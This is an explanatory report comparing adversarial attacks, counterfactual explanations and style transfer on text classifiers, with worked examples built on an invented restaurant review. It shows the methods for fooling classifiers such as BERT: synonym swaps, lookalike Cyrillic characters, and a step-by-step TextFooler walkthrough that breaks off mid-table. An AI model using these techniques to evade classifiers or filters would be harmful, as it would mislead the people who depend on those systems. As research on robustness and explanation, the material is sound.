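# Adversarial attacks, counterfactual explanations and style transfer: how three ways of rewriting text differ

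## Three ways to rewrite a text, and the terms for comparing them

Text perturbation means changing a text and comparing how a machine-learning model or a human reader treats the two versions. Researchers do it for three main purposes. In an adversarial attack, they look for a change that makes a model err. In a counterfactual explanation, they look for a change that would have altered a model's decision, and show it to someone who wants to know why the model made that decision. In style transfer, they change the style of a text, for instance by making it more formal or polite, while keeping its content. These practices developed in separate research communities, but they share many editing techniques, and all three can produce the same sentence.

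The three ways of rewriting are simplest to compare in text classification. A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. The usual test case is a sentiment classifier, which labels texts positive or negative and which researchers mostly try on film or restaurant reviews. In this report, x is a text, f is the classifier under study (the target model), f(x) is the model's prediction, and x' is any rewrite of x.

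The true label, O(x), is the label that competent human readers give to the text for the task at hand. A classifier's prediction can differ from the true label without any attack. The documentation for TextAttack, an open-source library for attacking language classifiers, includes an example in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* where a film-review classifier mislabelled 43 of 200 unaltered reviews. Some texts have no true label. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, mentions inputs on which even experts disagree, and inputs too unrealistic to have a correct answer. Readers would probably disagree about how to label "The soup was cold but the waiter was charming", unless the task comes with a rule for mixed reviews.

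### One sentence and three rewrites

The example here is a nine-word restaurant review: "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us." Readers find it negative, and the classifier predicts negative as well. The table shows the classifier's predictions for three rewrites. All the predictions are invented for illustration.

| Version | Text | True label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us | negative | negative |
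| Attack | The soup was chilly and the waiter overlooked us | negative | positive |
| Counterfactual | The soup was hot and the waiter welcomed us | positive | positive |
| Formal version | The soup arrived cold, and our waiter paid us no attention | negative | negative |

The attack swaps two words for near-synonyms, which changes the prediction but not the complaint, so the classifier is now wrong. The counterfactual describes a different evening, and the classifier labels it correctly. It explains the original prediction: had the soup been hot and the waiter welcoming, the prediction would have been positive. (We also assume that changing only one of the two words leaves the prediction negative, since otherwise a smaller rewrite would explain the decision better.) The formal version describes the same evening in a stiffer style, without changing the readers' label or the prediction. Formal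 definitions can build on these differences in what each rewrite changes and preserves.

### Where the three practices came from

Adversarial attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning; Freiesleben cites work by Dalvi and colleagues from 2004 on classical models. The present wave began with images in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that a small, carefully computed change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. On some image collections the altered pictures were "indistinguishable to the human eye", according to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), and the same altered picture often misled several classifiers with different designs or training data. TextAttack illustrates the effect with a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after a little noise is added. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Freiesleben reviews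 several possible explanations, including rare regions of the input space that the training data miss, the near-linear behaviour of many networks, and patterns in the data that predict the label well but that humans do not use. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues applied the image methods to a classifier of film reviews that labelled all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews correctly. They made it misclassify every one of those reviews by changing an average of about 9 words per review, where the average review had 71 words.

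Counterfactual explanations came out of a legal problem. People who receive an automated decision, such as a loan refusal, may want to know the reason, but a modern model can contain millions of interacting variables, and its owner may wish to keep it secret. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling the applicant what would have had to be different for the decision to change, without explaining the model's internal workings. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Such a statement could help a person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The underlying idea came from philosophy, chiefly David Lewis's account of "what if" statements, which evaluates a statement by considering the closest possible world in which its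 supposition is true. Martens and Provost had used a similar approach on text in 2013, explaining why a classifier labelled a web page "adult" by finding words whose removal would change the label.

Wachter and colleagues noted the similarity to adversarial attacks, calling the smallest change to an image that alters its class "a counterfactual by a different name". Freiesleben thinks this goes too far, and his loan example suggests why. An applicant would have got the loan if her salary had been €5,000 higher and she had had one fewer outstanding loan. She would also have got it by claiming two more pets than she owns, but only this second change would have tricked the bank.

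Style transfer grew out of automatic text generation. Early systems relied on hand-written grammars and templates, according to *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024). *Paraphrasing for Style* (Xu, Ritter and colleagues, 2012) instead used examples, pairing Shakespeare's plays with their modern translations. Few styles have so many matching texts, and much later work tried to do without them. The review *Text Style Transfer* (2020) traces many of the techniques to machine translation and to a method for images that combines the content of one picture with the style of another. In *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) trained a network to produce sentences with a chosen sentiment and tense. In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) learned to move sentences between two collections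 that differed in style but contained no matching pairs. The survey *Style Transfer* (2025) credits them with pioneering this approach. Human judges found that their method changed the sentiment and kept the content in only 41.5% of review sentences, against 41.0% for the model of Hu and colleagues. More recently, researchers have also prompted large language models to do the rewriting.

Much of the later confusion comes from that period's habit of treating sentiment as a kind of style. Shen and colleagues used sentiment as a test case for style, and Mukherjee and colleagues still list it beside politeness and formality. If a user asks a system built in this tradition for a positive version of the soup review, it could well return "The soup was hot and the waiter welcomed us", which is word for word the same as the counterfactual.

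### Why text has no invisible change

A digital image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change the brightness of every pixel by an amount too small to see. Thousands of these changes can add up to a large effect on the classifier. Text cannot be changed by such small amounts, since there is no word, for example, that is one per cent of the way from "cold" to "chilly".

Neural classifiers turn each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as its position in a space where words of similar use tend to lie near one another. Papernot and colleagues used 128 numbers per word and a dictionary of 10,000 words. They used the classifier's equations to compute which direction to move a word's embedding to weaken the prediction. But the resulting point is almost never the position of any word, so they searched the dictionary for the word that lay most nearly in the right direction,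 substituted it, and repeated the step with other words until the prediction changed. In their example, the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" became "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night". The attack changed one word in ten, and the change is easy to notice. They left the grammar of such sentences to future work. Shen and colleagues met the same obstacle in style transfer. Because language is discrete, they could not reuse the models that worked on images.

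TextAttack points out that two different texts are therefore never truly indistinguishable, and researchers use two other standards instead of invisibility. Visual similarity requires the rewrite to look almost the same as the original, as it does after a typing error or two. Semantic similarity requires it to be a paraphrase. An exception to the rule that readers can tell two texts apart is swapping a character for a lookalike, which leaves the wording unchanged. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" on most screens but has a different character code, so a program receives a different string while the reader sees no difference.

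The loss of invisibility matters because someone then has to check the true label. If nobody can see a change to a photograph of a pig, the photograph still shows a pig, and the label needs no checking. Readers of the soup review can see the word "chilly", so someone has to verify that they would still find the review negative.

### Four measures

Studies of rewriting report a handful of automatic scores, and most of them are simple to compute.

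**Word edit distance** is the smallest number of single-word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into x'. Dividing by the length of the longer text makes long and short texts comparable:

similarity = 1 − d(x, x') / max(|x|, |x'|)

Here d is the edit distance and |x| is the number of words in x. The attack and the counterfactual both replace the same two of the soup review's nine words, so each has a similarity to the original of 1 − 2/9 = 0.78, and the measure doesn't distinguish them. The formal version needs three substitutions ("arrived", "our", "paid") and two insertions ("no", "attention") and has eleven words, so its similarity is 1 − 5/11 = 0.55. That makes it the most distant of the three, even though it changes neither the facts nor the prediction. Counting letters instead of words doesn't fix the problem. The attack's changes, "cold" to "chilly" and "ignored" to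 "overlooked", take 4 + 7 = 11 letter edits, while the counterfactual's changes to "hot" and "welcomed" take only 3 + 5 = 8, so the rewrite that reverses the meaning counts as the smaller change.

**Cosine similarity** is an attempt to compare meanings instead of spellings. A separate model, such as Sentence-BERT, converts each whole text into one embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

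cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. If each embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25 = 0.96. Mukherjee and colleagues list this score, along with measures of word overlap, as a common test of whether a style transfer has kept the content. Ideally, the attack and the formal version would score high against the original soup review and the counterfactual would score lower, but how well such scores match human judgement has to be tested by experiment.

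**Perplexity** stands in for fluency. A language model such as GPT-2 estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and perplexity summarises how improbable the model finds the whole text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

N is the number of words, though in practice the units are often pieces of words. If every word in a ten-word sentence has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. If one word's probability drops to 1 in 20,000 and the others stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 40. A misplaced word like the "Excellent" in the film review can have this kind of effect. Low perplexity is not evidence that a rewrite has kept the original meaning, since a fluent sentence about something else will also score well.

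**Flip rate** is the share of rewrites that receive a different prediction from their originals:

flip rate = (number of pairs with f(x') ≠ f(x)) / (number of pairs)

In the soup example it is 2 out of 3. The formula does not use the true label, so the attack and the counterfactual both count as flips, even though the classifier labels the attack wrongly and the counterfactual correctly. When the rewrites are attacks, the measure is usually called the attack success rate, and its value depends on which texts the denominator includes. In the example from TextAttack, the software skipped the 43 reviews that the classifier already had wrong, attacked the other 157 and flipped 128 of them, a success rate of 81.5%. Out of all 200 reviews, the rate would be 64%. The library also reports accuracy after the attack, which is the share of all reviews that the classifier labelled correctly at first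 and that the attack failed to flip. Accuracy fell from 78.5% to 14.5% (29 of 200).

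## Defining the three methods by what must change and what must stay

A few conditions on the original text x and the rewrite x' specify what each method must change and what it must keep.

### Three sets of conditions

For attacks, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give a definition made for text. They start from a text x that the target model classifies correctly, and a set S(x) of rewrites that the attacker may use. A rewrite x' is an adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

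x' ∈ S(x), f(x') ≠ f(x), O(x') = O(x)

Changes to text can't be made invisible, so the attacker is limited instead to an allowed set of sentences, S(x). Chen and colleagues built theirs from synonyms, taken from each word's nearest neighbours in an embedding space, and let the attacker replace any number of words. Such sets grow quickly. If four words of the soup review have three synonyms each, S(x) contains 4⁴ = 256 sentences, including the original.

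A program can check the first two conditions, but a person has to judge the third. Replacing words with synonyms does not guarantee that it holds. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", which changes meaning when "competition" replaces "race". They rely on earlier human evaluations, in which synonym attacks preserved the meaning and the label most of the time.

For counterfactuals, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, state an optimisation problem:

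minimise d(x, x') subject to f(x') = y'

Here d is a distance, such as the word edit distance, and y' is some label other than f(x). In a two-label task, y' can only be the other label. With more labels, choosing y' is part of specifying what to explain. For example, if a classifier gives reviews one to five stars, explaining why a review got one star and not two requires a different rewrite from explaining why it got one star and not five.

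These conditions include no allowed set and no true label. Freiesleben points out that the missing allowed set affects whether a solution exists. If the model gives any text a different label from x, then some such text is closest to x, however far away it is. But an attacker may find nothing, because the allowed set S(x) may contain no rewrite that changes the prediction.

Style transfer needs different symbols. Let a(x) be the style of a text as readers perceive it, c(x) its content, and t the style that the user wants:

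a(x') = t, c(x') = c(x)

This definition doesn't limit how much of the wording may change. Wang and colleagues use this to tell the two tasks apart, since a style transfer may replace the whole sentence, while a counterfactual should change as little as possible. The definition also has no f. Researchers often run a classifier over the output to check that the style has changed, but they aren't trying to attack or explain that classifier. It is hard to decide what belongs in a(x) and what in c(x), and that choice determines which rewrites count as style transfer.

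The distinction between style transfer and counterfactuals is small in practice. Wang and colleagues generally exclude style transfer from their survey, but they include style transfer studies that also require minimal edits, and treat the two tasks as the same in those cases. Their list of counterfactual methods therefore contains a 2019 system introduced as a tool for "sentiment transfer".

### Four outcomes of a rewrite

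Suppose the classifier labels the original text correctly. A rewrite can then change or keep the true label, and change or keep the prediction. The table shows the four combinations for the soup review, again with invented predictions.

| | Prediction stays negative | Prediction becomes positive |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays negative** | The soup arrived cold, and our waiter paid us no attention | The soup was chilly and the waiter overlooked us (fickle) |
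| **True label becomes positive** | The soup was hot and the waiter spoiled us (obstinate) | The soup was hot and the waiter welcomed us |

Chen and colleagues coined the terms "fickle" and "obstinate" because they found the earlier names confusing (sensitivity-based and invariance-based, or over-sensitive and over-stable). A fickle example is an attack of the kind defined above, where the model's prediction changes although nothing relevant has changed. In an obstinate example, the prediction stays the same although something relevant has changed, so f(x') = f(x) and O(x') ≠ O(x). In the table, readers take "the waiter spoiled us" as praise, but "spoiled" may have appeared mostly in complaints about food in the classifier's training data. From here on, "adversarial example" means the fickle kind unless stated otherwise.

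A model can show both faults on the same input. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a widely used language model, to classify whether two Quora questions ask the same thing. It classified "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates with a probability of 92.2%. When they changed "digital" to "digitized" in the first question, BERT classified the pair as non-duplicates with a probability of 92.3%. When they instead changed "difference" to "sameness", which reverses the question's meaning, BERT still classified the pair as duplicates, and the probability rose to 97.6%.

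Chen and colleagues produced obstinate examples by replacing a single word with its antonym. This doesn't always change the true label. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies that we should do something outdoors, and it still does if "great" is replaced with "bad". They therefore chose tasks and labels for which an antonym was likely to change the label. In the Quora task, for example, they altered only pairs that started out as duplicates, since an antonym will rarely turn two unrelated questions into the same question.

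With two labels, the classifier is wrong in the fickle and obstinate cells and right in the other two. The flip rate counts only the right-hand column, so it misses obstinate examples. A classifier that never changed its prediction would resist every fickle attack but fail on every obstinate example. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when training models to withstand synonym attacks made them more prone to obstinate errors.

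A limit on distance can't separate the two faults either. In the soup review, the fickle rewrite is 11 letter edits from the original and the obstinate one only 8. A guarantee that the classifier's prediction stays the same within 11 letter edits would rule out the fickle rewrite, but it would also force the classifier to get "spoiled" wrong. Chen and colleagues call this problem "distance-oracle misalignment", a term from Tramèr and colleagues, where the oracle is whoever supplies the true label.

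A style transfer can fall into any of the four cells. The formal version of the review is in the top left, but it would move to the top right if the stiff wording misled the classifier. A system that treats sentiment as a style is meant to produce rewrites in the bottom row, and whether the prediction also changes depends on a classifier that the system may never have had access to.

### One objective for attacks and counterfactuals

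The case for treating attacks and counterfactuals as the same thing starts from how people search for them. Freiesleben writes down an objective that serves for both:

minimise d(x, x') + λ d'(f(x'), y')

The first term is the size of the edit. The second is the distance between the model's output and the desired label y', weighted by λ. For the soup review, let d be the number of replaced words and d' be 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to "positive". The probabilities below are invented.

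| Rewrite | Words replaced | Probability of "positive" | Total for λ = 1 | Total for λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 9.5 |
| hot, ignored | 1 | 0.30 | 1.70 | 8.0 |
| chilly, overlooked | 2 | 0.60 | 2.40 | 6.0 |
| hot, welcomed | 2 | 0.90 | 2.10 | 3.0 |

With λ = 1, the unchanged review has the lowest total, because the edit adds more to the total than the better prediction removes. With λ = 10, the rewrite with "hot" and "welcomed" has the lowest total, and this is the counterfactual. If the classifier had an odder weakness and gave "chilly, overlooked" a probability of 0.95, that rewrite's total would be 2 + 10 × 0.05 = 2.5, and the same search would return the attack. The objective doesn't include the true label, so whether the search returns the counterfactual or the attack depends on the classifier.

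Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, conclude from this shared problem that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are formally equivalent. The same computation seems to make a model's decisions understandable in some settings and baffling in others, a contrast they call an "explanatory divide".

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared particular algorithms. They worked with tabular data, such as loan applications, and assumed that near x the model's score is roughly linear, f(x) = w · x + b. The list w holds one weight for each feature, and the decision changes where the score crosses zero. The counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues then minimises

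(f(x') − s)² + λ d(x, x')

where s is the score to reach. This time λ multiplies the distance, so a smaller λ permits a larger edit. If d is the squared distance, the best step from x works out as

(s − f(x)) / (λ + ‖w‖²) · w

DeepFool, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, takes the step

−f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

Both steps go in the direction of w, the direction in which the score rises fastest. If s = 0, they differ only in λ. For example, if an applicant has a score of −5 and two features with weights (3, 4), then ‖w‖² = 25 and DeepFool moves her features by (0.6, 0.8), which brings the score to exactly zero. The counterfactual method with λ = 25 moves them half as far, by (0.3, 0.4). As λ shrinks towards zero, its step approaches DeepFool's.

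For settings where the two outputs differ, Pawelczyk and colleagues derived upper bounds on the distance between them. The bounds are tighter for inputs whose score is already near the target. In the example with λ = 25, the two outputs are 0.5 apart for the applicant with a score of −5 and 0.1 apart for the one with a score of −1. Pawelczyk and colleagues obtained a similar result for an attack by Carlini and Wagner. They also compared two methods, one from the attack literature and one from the counterfactual literature, that search inside a generative model so that the output resembles real data. The objectives of these methods are identical if both use the same generative model and can change any feature.

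These results are strong evidence that the two fields have been developing much the same algorithms. They apply less directly to text, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Because O appears in none of the formulas, the results also don't show whether the model is right or wrong about x', even when two algorithms return the same x'.

### Distance, meaning and purpose

Browne and Swift report that Wachter and colleagues gave two reasons for distinguishing useful counterfactuals from attacks. First, attacks on images use an unsuitable distance measure, which spreads tiny changes over many pixels, whereas an explanation should change only a few features. Second, the altered images do not come from the space of real images, so they do not describe possible worlds in the sense that Lewis's account requires.

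Browne and Swift reject both. Su and colleagues fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, which is the sparsest possible edit but doesn't explain anything. As for possible worlds, other researchers printed altered images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier, so deployed classifiers may be given such images in the real world.

Browne and Swift themselves think the important thing is what the changed features mean. A loan applicant knows what income is, but the redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why a classifier labelled an image "building". They think a counterfactual could explain an image classifier's decision if researchers knew what the classifier's internal units represent. Their imagined example is a picture that would have been labelled "car" instead of "building" if the unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active.

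Text is a difficult case for this view. Browne and Swift count letters among the raw data that carry little meaning, but most of the edits in the soup example replace whole words. "If you had written 'chilly' and 'overlooked', the classifier would have called your review positive" is an intelligible, true statement about the classifier, but the rewrite is still an attack. So even if explanations need intelligible features, those features can't be what separates counterfactuals from attacks. Freiesleben makes a similar objection using other kinds of data. Ballet and colleagues attacked models of tabular data by changing features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision, and other groups have produced seemingly meaningful counterfactuals for images.

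Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, accept that the optimisation problems are similar but hold that the terms are "not interchangeable", because people want different things from the results. A useful counterfactual for a loan applicant changes few features and none that she cannot alter, such as her country of origin, and it describes a plausible applicant. Each requirement can become a constraint or penalty in the optimisation problem. Attackers usually want a change that people will overlook, and they often push x' well past the point where the decision changes, so that the model gives the wrong answer with high confidence.

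Freiesleben replies that such wishes vary with the user. Someone may ask for a counterfactual to cheat the system, and will then prefer an inconspicuous one. An attacker may want a realistic input because unrealistic ones attract attention. He thinks a definition should sort rewrites the same way whatever their makers intended.

That demand is reasonable for a rewrite, but less so for an explanation. Freiesleben distinguishes a counterfactual, which is just a point in the model's input space, from a counterfactual explanation, which presents that point in a form that a person can understand. A text x' can be the closest one with a different prediction regardless of anyone's purpose, but it explains something only when someone shows it to a person who wants to understand the decision. Verma and colleagues are therefore right that purposes matter to good explanations, even if purposes can't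 distinguish the types of rewrite themselves.

### The perfect classifier

Freiesleben's own criterion is that the model must get an adversarial example wrong, while it may get a counterfactual right or wrong. He calls x' adversarial if it meets three conditions, where ε is the largest distance the attacker will accept:

d(x, x') < ε, f(x') ≠ f(x), f(x') ≠ O(x')

His counterfactual is the x' with the smallest d(x, x') among all inputs for which f(x') ≠ f(x).

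To show that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different things, he imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that gives the true label to every input that has one. A search for the image closest to a particular 3 but with a different prediction might return a 9 that looks rather like the original. This 9 is a counterfactual because it shows what would have changed the decision. It isn't an adversarial example, because the classifier is right to label it a 9. Since this classifier never gives a wrong label, it has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

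The argument counters the formal version of the equivalence claim. Browne and Swift's verbal description of adversarial examples says that the network misclassifies them, but their formula requires only a different prediction at the smallest distance. The equivalence holds for the formula because the formula doesn't require the new prediction to be wrong.

How much the argument proves depends on whether x' has a true label. The perfect classifier is right about every input that has a true label, but it also makes predictions for inputs that have none. Suppose a perfect sentiment classifier labels the soup review negative, and the closest text it labels positive is a mixed review on which readers cannot agree. The classifier is neither right nor wrong about this text. On Freiesleben's definition, the text isn't an adversarial example, because only an input with a true label can be one. Someone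 who thinks an attacker succeeds whenever she changes a prediction for no good reason might still call this an attack, and would deny that the perfect classifier is safe from attack.

Despite this objection, the two concepts still differ, because a single case that falls under only one of them is enough to show a difference. The image of the 9 is such a case, and so is the soup review with "hot" and "welcomed", which an ordinary, imperfect classifier labels correctly. Only the stronger claim, that a model could have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, requires the perfect classifier.

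Missing true labels are a bigger problem when the model's decision sets the standard. Browne and Swift observe that a prediction about a photograph can be checked against the photograph, but a loan, job or bail decision has no ground truth independent of the decision. If they are right, nothing could be an adversarial example for a loan model in Freiesleben's sense. Yet his example of an attack is an applicant who gets a loan by inventing two pets. To keep that example, he needs a standard by which the loan was a mistake, such as what an expert who knew the true facts would decide. Readers supply that standard for film reviews, but people may disagree about whose judgement should count for a program that ranks job applications.

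Freiesleben acknowledges that his definition relies on labels that may be expensive or unknown. He suggests that a model of what causes what might avoid this problem. An adversarial example would then be a small change to a causally irrelevant feature that changes the prediction. Two extra pets would qualify if pets don't affect whether people repay loans. He admits that such causal models are extremely difficult to obtain, and that they might be the wrong kind of description for pixels or sounds.

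The same objective produces mostly attacks on image classifiers and mostly sensible counterfactuals for loan models. Freiesleben explains this difference by the number of possible inputs. The training images cover a tiny part of the space of all possible images, and images of different classes lie far apart. A search for a nearby image with a different prediction will probably find one unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier is unreliable. Loan data have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and researchers often add constraints that keep x' close to real cases. Freiesleben leaves open whether a better distance measure for images would yield fewer attacks, though he doubts that distance fully explains the difference.

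### Why the closest rewrite matters

Freiesleben's second, lesser difference is how close the rewrite must be to the original. An attacker can use any rewrite that is close enough, and may even prefer one further from the model's decision boundary, because such examples more often fool other models. A counterfactual should be the closest possible rewrite, since any unnecessary change looks like part of the reason for the model's decision.

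Suppose a user asks why the soup review was negative and receives the rewrite "The soup was hot and the waitress welcomed us". The prediction is now positive, but it would also have been positive with "waiter". The user may conclude from the change that the classifier is biased against male staff. Freiesleben gives a similar example for loans, where a change of gender appears to be a cause of the decision even though it has no effect on it. He accepts that a merely close rewrite may still be worth showing, so this requirement is less strict than the one about mistakes.

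A text often has several closest rewrites, because word edit distances are whole numbers and ties are common. If no single-word edit changes the prediction on the soup review, then "hot, welcomed" and "chilly, overlooked" are both at the minimum distance of two. Both are counterfactuals by Freiesleben's definition, and the second is also an adversarial example. Molnar calls the existence of several equally good explanations the Rashomon effect, and Freiesleben considers it an open problem how many of them to show and which.

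Neither class therefore contains the other. The rewrite with "hot" and "welcomed" is a counterfactual but not an attack, and an attack that replaces three words when two would be enough is not a counterfactual. In his discussion, Freiesleben describes adversarial examples as special cases of "(more distal) misclassified counterfactuals", and Pawelczyk and colleagues take him to mean that adversarial examples are a subclass of counterfactuals. That is true only if "counterfactual" includes rewrites that are close but not the closest, which his formal definition excludes.

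### When a task has three labels

Chen and colleagues require that the true label stay the same, and Freiesleben requires that the model misclassify x'. When there are only two labels and the model classifies the original correctly, the same rewrites meet both conditions. Suppose f(x) and O(x) are both negative and f(x') is positive. The new prediction is then wrong exactly when the true label stays negative.

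If the classifier was already wrong about the original, a rewrite that keeps the true label and changes the prediction can correct the mistake. Suppose readers find a review negative but the classifier labels it positive. If the rewrite changes the classifier's label to negative and readers still find the review negative, the classifier is now right. Chen and colleagues avoid this by considering only correctly classified originals, as does TextAttack, which skips reviews that the classifier already gets wrong.

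With three labels, the conditions can differ even when the model classifies the original correctly. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and must predict whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it undecided (neutral). One pair from Chen and colleagues has the premise "But employers are still driving, and that's all that counts" and the hypothesis "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles, and that's all that matters". The true label is entailment, and BERT assigned it a probability of 99.3%.

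In Chen and colleagues' obstinate version, the hypothesis is about an employee instead of employers. The premise doesn't mention employees, but BERT still predicted entailment with 99.5% confidence. Their fickle version replaced "continued" with the supposed synonym "incessant" and "employers" in the premise with "employer". BERT changed its prediction to neutral, although Chen and colleagues still treat the pair as an entailment.

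In an invented case, "ceased" replaces "continued" and the model again answers neutral. The true label has changed from entailment to contradiction, and the prediction has changed from entailment to neutral. The model is wrong about the rewrite, so the rewrite is adversarial by Freiesleben's definition if the edit is small enough. It isn't fickle, because the true label has changed, and it isn't obstinate, because the prediction has changed too. It belongs in the bottom right of the table of four outcomes, together with rewrites that the model classifies correctly.

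For any number of labels, if the original prediction was correct and the true label stays the same, a changed prediction must be wrong. But a wrong prediction doesn't show that the true label stayed the same. Chen and colleagues also state a broader goal for an attacker, f(x') ≠ O(x'), which covers the "ceased" case along with fickle and obstinate examples. The narrower conditions are useful because they each isolate one fault. A fickle model changes its prediction when it should keep it, whereas in the "ceased" case the model is right to change its prediction but chooses the wrong new label.

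### Must a counterfactual change the readers' label?

In an appendix on terminology, Wang and colleagues write that adversarial examples change only the model's prediction, whereas counterfactuals "should ideally change both human and model predictions simultaneously". Freiesleben sets no such condition. He considers counterfactuals that the model classifies correctly acceptable and often desirable, but he still counts misclassified ones as counterfactuals.

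The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the word "ideally" does not appear in Wang and colleagues' formal definition. Like Freiesleben's, their optimisation problem includes f but not O. By that definition, "chilly, overlooked" could be a solution, and they mark it as a poor one only in their appendix.

The scope of their survey partly explains this. Its 66 studies include some in which human annotators edit a text until its label changes, which requires no target model. Many of the studies use the rewritten texts as training data, where the true label matters because a pair of texts is useful only if someone knows the correct label of each.

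Requiring the true label to change can do harm when the goal is to explain a particular decision. A classifier that calls the soup review positive once the soup is described as "chilly" has a defect, and the reviewer has good reason to want to know about it. A method that discards every rewrite whose true label stays the same would hide that defect from her. Freiesleben says misclassified counterfactuals are desirable for contesting decisions and finding bugs. The reviewer should see other rewrites as well, since she would learn little from oddities like "chilly" alone about how the classifier treats ordinary reviews. A condition on O should therefore apply to counterfactual training data but not to counterfactual explanations.

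In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) define a textual counterfactual much more broadly, as the result of a targeted change to a text with everything else held equal. Neither the prediction nor the true label has to change. They call minimal edits that change the prediction contrastive examples, and they treat adversarial attacks as one way of generating these. Under their definitions, an attack is a kind of counterfactual, so Freiesleben's dispute with Browne and Swift does not arise.

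They put concept counterfactuals in a separate group. These measure how much a property of a text, such as its writer's gender, affects the prediction. The researcher changes that property, keeps the rest of the text the same, and takes the difference between the model's two outputs. Averaging these differences over many texts, and adjusting for other factors that vary with the property, gives an estimate of its overall effect on the model's predictions.

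On this definition, the formal version of the soup review can also be a counterfactual, provided that only its formality has changed. If the classifier gave the original a 95% probability of being negative and the formal version 93%, formality would have lowered that probability by two percentage points for this review. Both predictions are negative, so the rewrite is not a counterfactual under the definitions of Wang and colleagues or Freiesleben. Calderon and Reichart treat the small difference as the finding, and would treat a difference of zero as a finding too.

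## Producing an adversarial example

A program attacking a classifier has an enormous number of possible rewrites to choose from. Three synonyms for each of four words gave the soup review 256 versions, and three synonyms for each of a hundred words would give 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. No program can test that many, so an attack has to pick out the few hundred or few thousand worth testing.

### The four components

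*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the software library of that name, divides an attack into four components. The goal function determines from the model's output whether the attack has succeeded, for instance by checking whether the label has changed. The transformation produces candidate rewrites, perhaps by swapping a word for a synonym from a thesaurus or a letter for a lookalike. The constraints rule out candidates that differ too much from the original, such as those that change a word's part of speech or fall below a minimum similarity score. The search method determines which candidates to test on the model and which to modify further.

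The components are interchangeable. Morris and colleagues rebuilt 16 published attacks from them, and eight of these use the same search method, which ranks the words by importance and goes through them in that order. To attack a translation program instead of a classifier, a researcher can take an existing attack and change only the goal function.

The goal function tests whether f(x') ≠ f(x), and the transformation and constraints together determine the allowed set S(x). The constraints make it likely that the true label stays the same, but no component tests this. In an example from Morris and colleagues, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" changes a BERT classifier's prediction from positive (99% confidence) to negative (100%). Few readers would dispute that the new sentence is still positive, but synonym swaps often preserve meaning less well.

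### TextFooler on the soup review

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which researchers still use as a baseline. It is a black-box attack, meaning that it sends texts to the model and reads the answers without looking inside. It does need the probability of each label as well as the label itself. Suppose the classifier gives "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us" a 0.95 probability of being negative. (All the scores in this walkthrough are invented.)

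TextFooler starts by ranking the words. It deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the current label falls:

importance of w = p(negative | x) − p(negative | x without w)

Removing "ignored" lowers the probability to 0.60, so that word's importance is 0.35. Removing "cold" lowers it to 0.75, for an importance of 0.20. "Soup" and "waiter" score 0.02 each. If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. It then excludes stop words such as "the" and "and", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

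Next, TextFooler takes the most important word, "ignored", and looks up its nearest neighbours, up to 50 of them, in an embedding space adjusted to put synonyms close together. It keeps those that have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to "ignored". It substitutes each remaining word into the sentence and measures the cosine similarity between the new sentence and the old one, using embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Only sentences above a threshold, here 0.80, go to the classifier.

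| Word | Candidate | Sentence similarity | Probability of "negative" | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored | ignorance | – | – | rejected, a noun |
| ignored | disobeyed | 0.74 | – | rejected, below the threshold |
| ignored | neglected | 0.93 | 0.93 | weaker than "overlooked" |
| ignored | overlooked | 0.91 | 0.70 | chosen, lowest probability |
| cold | flu | – | – | rejected, a noun |
| cold | frosty | 0.87 | 0.35 | changes the prediction |
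| cold | chilly | 0.90 | 0.40 | changes the prediction, chosen as more similar |

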